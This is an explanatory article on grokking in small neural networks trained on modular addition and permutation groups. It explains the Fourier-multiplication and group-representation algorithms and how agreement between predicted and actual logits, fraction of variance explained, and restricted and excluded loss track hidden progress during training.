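# Agreement between predicted and actual logits as a measure of progress during grokking

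## What is grokking, and what logits does the hypothesised algorithm predict?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on examples it has not seen. After much more training, during which its results hardly change, it becomes accurate on the unseen examples too, often abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, reports that this happens almost only in small, closed tasks, such as filling in an arithmetic table.

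On small tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the procedure that the trained network follows, calculate the outputs this procedure would give, and find when during training the network's actual outputs began to match them. The match can start to improve well before accuracy on unseen examples does. That alone does not show whether the procedure formed gradually or was complete before accuracy rose.

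### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 40 gives 90 and 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on 30% of those pairs, about 3,830. Test accuracy is the accuracy on the other 8,900 or so, called the held-out pairs.

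The network receives each number as a separate symbol, a list of 113 entries with a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

For every pair, the network produces 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit counts as the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all 113 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The network is trained to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the pairs. The loss is about 4.7 when the network spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers, and 0 when it puts all of it on the right answer.

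Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only while the training loss keeps pushing it back up. Researchers periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can measure the network as it was at epoch 2,000 or 9,000 after training ends.

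In these runs training accuracy reached 100% early on. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

### Grokking as first reported

Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the name in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small two-layer transformers on tables of this kind. The network gets some of the cells and has to fill in the rest, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

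The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training share was around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to 99% accuracy by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together, and there is little or no grokking. The networks never got beyond memorising some tables, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where even training on 95% of the cells was not enough.

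The evidence is mixed on whether grokking requires weight decay. Weight decay helped more than any other change Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But they deliberately left it out of the division run to emphasise how late the improvement can come. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. They cite an argument by Thilak and co-authors that an anomaly in the optimiser can act as a hidden regulariser, which might reconcile the two findings.

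### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one of their trained networks and proposed that it adds by rotation, using a four-step procedure they named Fourier multiplication.

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** Choose a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56, and set w_k = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the angle w_k·a, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. With k = 1 the numbers 0 to 112 sit around a circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 14, going up by one means jumping 14 places round the circle. Frequencies above 56 add nothing, since k and 113 − k give the same cosines.

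2. **Add the two angles.** Write A for the angle w_k·a and B for the angle w_k·b. The school identities then give the cosine and sine of their sum, which is w_k(a+b):
   cos(A+B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
   sin(A+B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

3. **Compare the total with each possible answer c.** The same kind of identity gives
   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

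4. **Add up the frequencies.** The predicted logit for answer c is
   Σ α_k · cos(w_k(a+b−c)),
   where the sum runs over a handful of frequencies and each α_k is a positive weight.

A cosine never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Every term equals 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. The algorithm needs no separate step to reduce a + b modulo 113, because 113 steps round the circle make k full turns and end where they began.

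Step 2 is the hard step for a network because it requires multiplying terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Nanda and colleagues place this multiplication in the attention and neuron layers in the middle of the transformer. Step 3 is easier because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for a given c, so the last layer can hold them as weights.

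The formula doesn't specify which frequencies appear or how large their weights are. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four. So a researcher has to examine the trained network before writing down its predicted logits. The hypothesis does specify the shape of the logits, because each frequency's contribution to any of the 113 × 113 × 113 logits (about 1.4 million) depends only on how far c is from the right answer.

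### Why several frequencies beat one

A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest logit, but only by a small margin. Modulus 7 has only three distinct frequencies, so the whole calculation fits in a table. The example is 5 + 4, which equals 2 modulo 7, with all weights set to 1. The answers 1 and 3 are off by one, 0 and 4 are off by two, and 5 and 6 are off by three.

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
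|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Lead over the best wrong answer | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |
| Lead divided by number of frequencies | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

Some of the growth in the lead comes from adding more terms, which the last row corrects for. The rest comes from interference between the cosines, which all peak at the right answer but partly cancel at wrong ones. With a total weight of 10, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 96% if it uses one frequency, and 99.995% if it spreads the weight evenly over three. Since weight decay penalises large weights, using several frequencies seems to be a way to reach a low loss with a smaller penalty.

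With modulus 113, a wrong answer can score much closer to the correct one. Frequency 14 gives an answer that is off by 8 a value of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990, so the two together rule it out. They do not rule out an answer that is off by 16, which both give values above 0.96. Frequency 52 gives that answer a clearly negative value, which lowers its total. Ruling out all such answers takes few frequencies. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites a result by McCracken and co-authors that on the order of log p frequencies are enough for modulus p.

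If a network uses every frequency equally, all the wrong answers get the same logit, as in the last column of the table. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found something close to this in wide two-layer networks with modulus 23, where all 11 frequencies appeared. Their analysis also showed that each neuron's signal in these networks carries an extra factor, cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), which depends on the gap between the two inputs. Even after hundreds of neurons have averaged out most of the noise, this factor leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half the height of the true one. For 3 + 9, the true peak is at 12 and the false ones are at 6 and 18. The false peaks don't reduce accuracy, but the predicted logits don't include them, so a network can add by rotation and still produce logits that the formula only partly matches. The exact heights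 apply only to an idealised network, because the proof assumes evenly spread neurons and replaces the usual activation function with squaring.

### From modular addition to any finite group

Addition modulo 113 is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. When combining several elements, the placement of brackets doesn't affect the result. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S₅. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

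In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on S₅, using 40% of the 14,400 pairs of elements and one logit for each of the 120 possible answers. These networks also grok. To explain them, they proposed an algorithm called group composition via representations, which includes Fourier multiplication as a special case and in theory works for every finite group.

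A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of the group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements, i.e. ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). An irreducible representation cannot be broken up into smaller representations. Every finite group has finitely many of these, up to a change of basis, and all its other representations are built from them. The character of an element, χ(a), is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries.

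The algorithm then runs much as before. The network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For each possible answer c it multiplies by the matrix of c's inverse and takes the trace, which gives

χ(abc⁻¹).

This is the predicted logit for one representation. When a network uses several, the prediction is a weighted sum of their characters. For addition modulo 113, each frequency w_k corresponds to one irreducible representation, in which ρ(a) is the two-by-two matrix that rotates the plane by the angle w_k·a. The trace of this matrix is twice the cosine of the angle, so the character of abc⁻¹ is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which contains the same cosine as before. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also describes modular addition using representations, as a first step towards a theory of how networks learn groups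 in which order matters.

The predicted logits peak at c = ab because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. Its matrix is the d × d identity matrix, which has d ones on its diagonal, so its trace is d. No other element's matrix has a larger trace. Every element of a finite group has some positive power equal to the identity, so the same power of its matrix is the identity matrix, and the matrix's d eigenvalues are all complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of these eigenvalues, so it cannot be larger than d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix.

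Ties are possible because a representation can map elements other than the identity to the identity matrix. A representation that doesn't is called faithful, and it gives the right answer the highest logit outright. The rotations for modulus 113 are all faithful because 113 is prime, so a wrong answer's logit can come close to the right answer's but never equal it.

### The sign of a permutation

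The simplest useful representation of S₅ is the sign representation. A given reordering can be built from swaps of two objects in many ways, but the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. The sign representation assigns +1 to even reorderings and −1 to odd ones. These are one-by-one matrices, so the character is the number itself, and the predicted logit for answer c is sign(a) × sign(b) × sign(c). This product can only be +1 or −1, so many answers get the same logit.

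Suppose a is a single swap, which is odd, and b cycles three objects, which takes two swaps and is even. Then ab is odd, and the predicted logit is +1 for all 60 odd reorderings and −1 for all 60 even ones. The right answer ties with the 59 other odd reorderings for the highest logit, so a network that used only sign could be right at most 1 time in 60, compared with 1 in 120 for a random guess.

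Because it is so small, this case also shows how a network can carry out the multiplication. Its neurons apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then

ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) = 2st.

Four neurons are enough. Chughtai and colleagues found seven neurons doing this job in their main network.

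That network combined sign with a second representation, the standard one, which has four rows and is faithful. Its character is the number of objects that a reordering leaves in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4. An answer that differs from it by one swap leaves three objects in place and scores 2, and one that differs by a cycle of three scores 1. The standard representation can solve the task by itself, with a lead of 2. Adding the sign with equal weight raises the right answer to 5 and lowers the answers one swap away to 1. The best wrong answers are then those that differ by a cycle of three, which score 2, so the lead grows to 3. The sign is almost useless alone, but it helps here for the same reason that frequency 35 helps when combined with frequency 14.

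All of this describes what the logits would be if the hypothesis is right. Other algorithms may predict very similar logits.

### What a progress measure has to do

The idea of looking for hidden progress in a training run comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Their networks had to report whether the number of ones in a few positions of a long bit string was odd or even, without being told which positions counted. The error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The networks did not seem to be searching at random for the right positions, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million trials succeeded near the start. Barak and colleagues also found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training did move during the plateau. They called such a quantity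 a progress measure, meaning a single number that can be computed from the state of the training run and helps predict how long success will take.

Nanda and colleagues require a progress measure to meet three conditions in relation to a sudden change in performance.

- It is **smoother**: it changes gradually where performance jumps.
- It comes **earlier**: it starts to move before performance does.
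- It has a **causal link** to the change: what it measures helps to bring the jump about.

These three conditions are worth separating because a quantity can meet one or two and fail the rest. The epoch counter is smooth and starts well before any jump, but it explains nothing. Training accuracy rises early, but it reflects memorisation and provides little evidence about the general method. The probability that a network gives to the right answer on held-out pairs is often smoother than test accuracy, but it is computed from the same logits, so it may only show the same event in finer detail. A researcher can judge the first two conditions by comparing curves. The third requires an intervention, such as removing or holding back the supposed mechanism and observing how this affects the jump. Barak and colleagues' definition requires only prediction, and a quantity can predict an event without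 helping to cause it.

Agreement between predicted and actual logits is a candidate for all three, though it fits the newest definition imperfectly. Barez and colleagues describe a progress measure as a quantity defined on a network's internals, but logits are outputs. Chughtai and colleagues present their comparison of logits with characters as a black-box check, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues add that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The same is true here, since the key frequencies come from the end of the run. Nanda and colleagues mention that one of their own measures can avoid this if it is computed for all 56 frequencies at every checkpoint and the largest value is taken. They report that this gives broadly similar curves.

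## How is agreement between predicted and actual logits calculated?

For every combination of two inputs and an answer, the hypothesised algorithm gives a predicted logit and the network gives an actual logit. The usual way to compare them has four steps, which Chughtai and colleagues describe in the most detail.

1. Run the saved network on all n² input pairs and record the logit l(a,b,c) for each of the n answers. This gives 120³ = 1,728,000 numbers for S₅ and about 1.44 million for addition modulo 113.
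2. Centre the logits. For each pair, this means subtracting the mean of its n logits from every one of them.
3. Fill a table of the same size with the predicted logits for one component of the algorithm. These are cos(w_k(a+b−c)) for a frequency and χ(abc⁻¹) for a representation.
4. Write out both tables as long lists in the same order and measure how similar the lists are.

Centring removes any constant that the network adds to all of a pair's logits. Such offsets don't change the softmax output, but Chughtai and colleagues note that networks learn them. Without centring, an offset shared by all pairs would look like agreement with the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every element and is useless for the task. The predicted logits don't need centring because for each pair they already sum to zero over the n answers.

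### Logit similarity

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which Chughtai and colleagues call the logit similarity:

s = Σ l·p / √(Σ l² × Σ p²)

Here l is a centred logit, p is the predicted logit for the same a, b and c, and each sum runs over all combinations of a, b and c. The score is 1 if the actual logits are a positive multiple of the predicted ones, −1 if they are a negative multiple, and 0 if the two sets of logits, treated as vectors, are at right angles. Since both sets have a mean of zero, the score is also their ordinary correlation coefficient.

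Chughtai and colleagues calculated this score for each of the six non-trivial irreducible representations of S₅, and counted a representation as key if it scored above 0.005. In their main network, sign scored 0.509, standard scored 0.767, and the other four scored zero.

Each similarity compares the logits with only one component, so a score well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean a poor match. Suppose a network's logits are 3 times one cosine plus 4 times another. The similarities are then 0.6 and 0.8, even though the two cosines together reproduce the logits perfectly. With five equally weighted frequencies, each similarity is 0.45. A component's similarity can also fall when its own contribution hasn't changed. If the second weight in the first example grows from 4 to 12, the first similarity drops from 0.6 to 0.24.

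### Fraction of variance explained

Nanda and colleagues compared the logits with all five key frequencies at once. They used ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights α_k that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The residual is what remains of each logit after subtracting the fitted prediction:

r(a,b,c) = l(a,b,c) − Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then

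FVE = 1 − Σ r² / Σ l²

The agreement is 1 if the fitted logits match the actual ones exactly, and 0 if the best fit sets every weight to zero.

The two measures are closely related, because the predicted logits of different irreducible representations are at right angles to each other. To see why, fix a and b and let c run through the group. Then abc⁻¹ takes the value of each element exactly once, so

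Σ_c χ₁(abc⁻¹)·χ₂(abc⁻¹) = Σ_g χ₁(g)·χ₂(g)

The sum on the right is zero for any two different irreducible representations, by Schur's orthogonality relation. For the cosines, this follows from the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A+B) + cos(A−B), since cos(A+B) and cos(A−B) each sum to zero over all 113 answers. For the sign and standard representations of S₅, the sum is short enough to write out because both characters depend only on the kind of reordering.

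| Kind of reordering | Number of them | Sign | Standard | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in place | 1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | −1 | 2 | −20 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | +1 | 1 | 20 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | +1 | −1 | −24 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | | | 0 |

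When components are at right angles, adding one to the fit doesn't change the best weights for the others, and the components' squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. The FVE is therefore the sum of the squared logit similarities. In the example with weights 3 and 4, the FVE is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

For the main S₅ network, the calculation is

0.509² + 0.767² = 0.259 + 0.588 ≈ 0.85

Chughtai and colleagues report that the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance, which agrees to within rounding. Both characters have the same length as vectors, so the ratio of the similarities is also the ratio of the weights. In this network, the standard character's weight is about 1.5 times the sign character's.

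The table also shows that FVE depends mostly on how the logits rank and space the wrong answers. The squares of the standard character add up to 120 for each input pair. The right answer contributes 16 of that, and the 119 wrong answers contribute the other 104, or 87%. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the highest logit, so a network can be accurate without having a high FVE.

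*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained on addition modulo 31 with three learning rules, all of which reached a test accuracy of at least 97%. Waves in a + b − c explained 57% of the variance with ordinary training, 42% when every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, and 90% when a controller steered the outputs towards their targets during training. For the first two rules, the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair, even though they were fitted only to training pairs. A low FVE therefore doesn't show that the predicted part of the logits is too weak to solve the task. The large residual also seems to differ from network to network. With ordinary training, the residuals of networks with different starting weights had a correlation of only 0.235, which is little evidence that they all learned the same second method.

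### Replacing the logits with the fitted version

In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the five cosines explained 95% of the variance at the end of training, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the actual and fitted logits. Five components would explain about 0.0003% of the variance in a random list of this length, but a network that solves the task in some other way would be a fairer comparison.

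They then discarded the actual logits and calculated the test loss from the fitted ones. The loss fell by about 80%, from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 4.7·10⁻⁸. Chughtai and colleagues did the same with the two characters on S₅, and the loss fell by 70%. They also write that removing the remaining 15% of the logits leaves the loss unchanged, which appears to describe the same operation. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but including the residual does not lower the loss in either version.

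Leaving out the residual makes the copy of the logits less exact but lowers the loss. When a network is already confident, the loss on a pair is roughly the sum of e^(−lead) over the wrong answers, where the lead is how far the right answer's logit is above the wrong one's. Suppose the residual raises every lead by 2 on half of the pairs and lowers every lead by 2 on the other half. The average change in the leads is zero, but the loss grows much more on the second half than it shrinks on the first. The average loss is then 3.8 times as high as it would be without the residual, so removing the residual would lower it by 73%. These improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since a loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷ already means near certainty about the right answer.

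Chughtai and colleagues also removed the predicted part and kept the rest. Without the standard component, the loss rose from about 2.4·10⁻⁶ to 7.23, which is worse than the 4.8 a network would get by assigning equal probability to all 120 answers. Without the sign component, the loss rose only to 0.0006, so the network still assigned almost all of the probability to the right answers. Sign accounts for 26% of the variance in the logits, but this network hardly depends on it, so a component's share of the variance doesn't reliably show how much the network depends on that component.

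### Choices that change the curve

To follow a training run, researchers repeat the calculation at each checkpoint and plot the scores. The shape of the curve depends on several choices.

Nanda and colleagues refitted the five weights at every checkpoint. This gives each checkpoint its highest possible score, so the curve is never below the one computed with weights frozen at their final values. Suppose the finished network has weights of 3 and 4 on two components, and an earlier checkpoint contains only the first component. With refitting, the FVE at that checkpoint is 100%. With frozen weights, the cosine similarity to the final mixture is 0.6, so the FVE is 0.6 squared, or 36%. The refitted curve therefore shows whether the logits are built from the right components, but only the frozen curve shows how close they are to the final mixture.

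Refitting also allows negative weights. A network with the logits −cos(w_k(a+b−c)) would give the right answer the lowest logit for every input pair and still have an FVE of 100%. Its logit similarity would be −1, so plotting the similarities or the weights as well helps detect such cases.

The fit can use all 56 frequencies or only the key ones. Fitting all 56 is the same as replacing each logit with the average of all logits whose answers are equally far from the right one. This requires no knowledge of the finished network, but anything in the logits that depends on that distance then counts towards agreement, including, to some extent, memorised answers.

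Using only the key components gives a stricter score, but those components are chosen after training, so the curve won't show one that the network builds and later drops. Chughtai and colleagues saw some smaller S₅ networks discard the sign representation late in training, apparently to make room for a larger one. They plot the similarity for all six non-trivial representations, which would reveal such a change.

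Restricted loss, one of the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues propose, relies on the same hindsight. It is the loss when only the parts of the logits at the key frequencies are kept. It is less constrained than the five-weight fit, with 2,260 coefficients instead of five. For each of the 113 answers, it keeps 20 products of sines and cosines of the inputs, each with the coefficient it has in the network's logits.

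Both groups of researchers calculated their fits on all input pairs, not only the held-out ones. A network that has memorised a training pair gives the right answer a high logit, and so does the algorithm, so some of the memorisation counts as agreement. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same problem in an attempt to split a network's logits into a general part and a memorised part. The two parts are correlated on the training pairs, so the method tends to overestimate the general part. Probably for this reason, the memorised part appeared in some runs to strongly lower the logits of the right answers on training pairs.

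Using only held-out pairs avoids the problem. The squared similarities still add up to the FVE, because the components are at right angles for each pair separately. Another option is to fit on training pairs and score on held-out ones. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) do this with the network's hidden features instead of its logits. At each checkpoint, they fit a new output layer to the training pairs and measure its accuracy on the held-out pairs, without putting it into the network.

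Whether a curve looks smooth depends partly on whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic, but the choice of axis doesn't affect whether the curve rises before test accuracy does. The S₅ runs lasted 250,000 epochs. On a linear axis, the first 250 epochs take up 0.1% of the width, so any change during them looks like a vertical jump. On a logarithmic axis that starts at epoch 1, the same epochs take up 44% of the width, and the change can look gradual. Late changes look more sudden on the logarithmic axis, because the stretch from epoch 50,000 to epoch 100,000 shrinks from 20% of the width to about 6%.

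### What a scale-free score leaves out

If all the logits double, logit similarity and FVE stay the same. Accuracy also stays the same, because the answers keep their order, but the loss changes. For example, if a network with modulus 113 uses every frequency equally, all 112 wrong answers have the same logit. The right answer has a probability of 2.4% if its logit is 1 higher than theirs and 99.5% if it is 10 higher, but the FVE is 100% in both cases.

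This matters during training because making the logits larger is an easy way to reduce the loss. Chughtai and colleagues note that multiplying a whole circuit by a constant above 1 lowers the loss but increases the weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan add that without regularisation the training loss can keep falling as the logits grow, but with weight decay it can level off above zero.

Logits can fit the prediction well even when the differences between them are small. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the controller-trained networks had the best fit, 90%, but on training pairs the logit of the right answer exceeded the highest wrong logit by only 0.54 on average. With ordinary training, the fit was 57% and the average lead was 5.02. With a lead of 0.54, the probability of the right answer is at most 63%.

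A scale-free score can also rise because the part it measures grows or because everything else shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point this out for their own measure, the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b, and it is true of FVE too. If the squares of the predicted part add up to 1 and those of the residual to 9, the FVE is 10%. It rises to 50% if the first sum grows to 9 or the second shrinks to 1. In the first case the network has strengthened the algorithm, and in the second it has only removed something else, such as memorised answers.

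Plotting the fitted weights separates the two cases, because the weights grow only when the predicted part of the logits grows. Nanda and colleagues include such a plot for their five cosines. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a similar coefficient on a simpler task, in which a network has to tell whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). There is one logit per pair, so the logits form a 48 × 48 table, and the rule predicts a checkerboard with entries of +1/48 and −1/48. At each checkpoint, the researchers subtract the mean of the table, multiply each entry by the matching entry of the checkerboard, and add up the results. The total doubles when the logits double, and it doesn't change if the network loses only parts of its logits that are at right angles to the checkerboard. The FVE is the square of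 this total divided by the sum of the squared centred logits.

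## What did the measurements show over the course of training?

Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues made the first measurements of this kind in 2023. The former followed networks learning addition modulo 113, and the latter did the same for S₅. Both groups found traces of the general algorithm thousands of epochs before test loss dropped. They used restricted and excluded loss to divide training into phases, and Chughtai and colleagues also tracked the logit similarity of each representation.

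### Calculating restricted and excluded loss

The main network for modular addition is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and set the weight decay to 1. Every update used all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs, so one epoch is one update and the curves have no noise from random batches.

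At each checkpoint, both losses come from the network's own logits.

1. Take the logits for one answer c on all input pairs. They form a table with 113 rows, one for each a, and 113 columns, one for each b.
2. Rewrite the table as a sum of 12,769 waves, each of which is a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. This is a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and it loses no information.
3. Pick out the waves that the algorithm needs. For each key frequency these are cos·cos, sin·sin, sin·cos and cos·sin, which combine into cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). Five key frequencies make 20 waves.
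4. For the restricted loss, keep these 20 waves and the constant, and set everything else to zero. For the excluded loss, set the 20 waves to zero and keep everything else.
5. Do this for every answer c, rebuild the logits and calculate the loss.

The excluded loss uses only training pairs. Memorised answers don't help on other pairs, so only the loss on training pairs can show how much the network still relies on memorisation.

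Both measures assume that memorisation is spread thinly over the frequencies. If the memorised part of the logits were spread evenly over all 12,769 waves, the 20 key ones would hold 0.16% of it. Removing them would barely affect the memorised answers, and keeping only them would discard nearly all of the memorisation. The spread can't be perfectly even, because memorised answers are also correct and so depend partly on a + b, but the measures only need the key waves to contain little memorisation.

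Both losses also use the key frequencies of the finished network. If the network used another frequency at epoch 3,000 and dropped it later, excluded loss would count that frequency's contribution as memorisation.

A made-up example shows why the excluded and restricted losses tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose that on some training pair the right answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the 112 wrong ones at both an early and a late checkpoint, which gives a training loss of 0.005 both times. At the early checkpoint, the key frequencies contribute 2 of the 10 and everything else contributes 8. Removing the key frequencies leaves a lead of 8 and an excluded loss of 0.04, while keeping only the key frequencies leaves a lead of 2 and a restricted loss of 2.8. At the late checkpoint the contributions are swapped, so the excluded loss rises to 2.8 and the restricted loss falls to 0.04,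 while the training loss stays the same even though the network has changed its method almost completely.

### Three phases in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period that lasts until training ends at epoch 40,000.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls quickly | Flat | Stays low |
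| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Sparsity over frequencies (Gini coefficient) | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss. The network fits its training pairs just as well without the key frequencies, so it isn't yet using them.

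Training loss and test loss both stay flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but the other two measures change. Excluded loss rises throughout, which means that the network depends more and more on the key frequencies for answers it already got right. Restricted loss starts to fall, so the part of the logits at those frequencies is getting better at the task. From these two curves, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network moves smoothly from memorised answers to Fourier multiplication and that the circuit is in place well before grokking.

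During training, keeping only the key frequencies in the logits improved the network's accuracy. The network could therefore already generalise to some extent, but the other components of its logits lowered its accuracy.

Test loss drops during cleanup. Restricted loss keeps falling at the same time, and its curve bends where grokking begins. So the mechanism was still improving when test loss dropped, and it was not yet finished at the epoch 9,400 boundary.

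Weight decay directly reduces the sum of squared weights, which falls in both of the later phases. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. Once Fourier multiplication works well, the network can fit the training pairs without the memorised answers. Those answers need larger weights, so weight decay removes them. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, so the network apparently never started to build the circuit, but Nanda and colleagues show only one such run.

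The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, here measures how unequally a weight matrix is spread over the frequencies. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates. A matrix with five equally strong frequencies out of 56 and no others would score 0.91. Nanda and colleagues calculated the coefficient for the embedding, which turns the input numbers into vectors, and for the combined map from the neurons to the logits. It rose sharply during cleanup, which means that the weights at all but a few frequencies were disappearing, as they should if the network was losing its memorised answers.

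Networks can generalise without a high Gini coefficient. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. With half of the neurons switched off at a time, two of three networks reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸. The Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only about 0.25, compared with 0.76 for a network trained with weight decay on 40% of the pairs. The rise in sparsity is evidence about how cleanup happens under weight decay specifically.

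### How far the agreement curve goes

In modular addition, the 95% agreement between predicted and actual logits was measured on the finished network, so it can't show when a phase of training began or ended. The phase boundaries come from other measurements. The fits that Nanda and colleagues report for other networks, which range from 64% to 99%, were also measured at the end of training.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" plots the five fitted weights over training, one for each term cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The weights grow, and their curves bend at the phase boundaries. The predicted part of the logits therefore gets larger, but the plot doesn't show what share of the logits it makes up at, say, epoch 5,000.

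Calculating the excluded loss with one key frequency removed at a time gives curves that follow the same pattern as the combined curve, with the network passing gradually from memorising to generalising. This rules out the possibility that a single frequency is responsible for all of the change in the combined curve.

The same phases appeared in the four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights. All five had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but they took different amounts of time to build the circuit and clean up afterwards. Two-layer networks had messier curves because their loss repeatedly spiked during training. In the run that Nanda and colleagues plotted, excluded loss still changed fairly smoothly before grokking.

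### The same phases on S₅

Chughtai and colleagues said they repeated the analysis on S₅ because a method that works on one task may depend on some peculiarity of that task. Their network is simpler, with no attention. It turns each of the two reorderings into a vector of 256 numbers and feeds both vectors into a single layer of 128 neurons. They trained it on 5,760 of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs, with the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay as the modular addition study.

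Everything takes longer than in modular addition, and the logit similarities provide dates that the losses do not.

| Epoch | What happens | Curve that dates it |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 | The sign representation appears in the logits | Logit similarity |
| About 2,000 | Memorisation ends | Excluded loss, training loss, sum of squared weights |
| About 50,000 | The standard representation appears in the logits | Logit similarity |
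| 87,000 | Test loss starts to drop and cleanup begins | Test loss, sum of squared weights |
| 120,000 | Cleanup ends | Test loss, restricted loss, sum of squared weights |

The sign representation appears during memorisation, long before the period that Chughtai and colleagues call circuit formation. The network therefore already uses one piece of the general algorithm while it is still memorising its training pairs, which is a clear example of the partial overlap they describe between phases.

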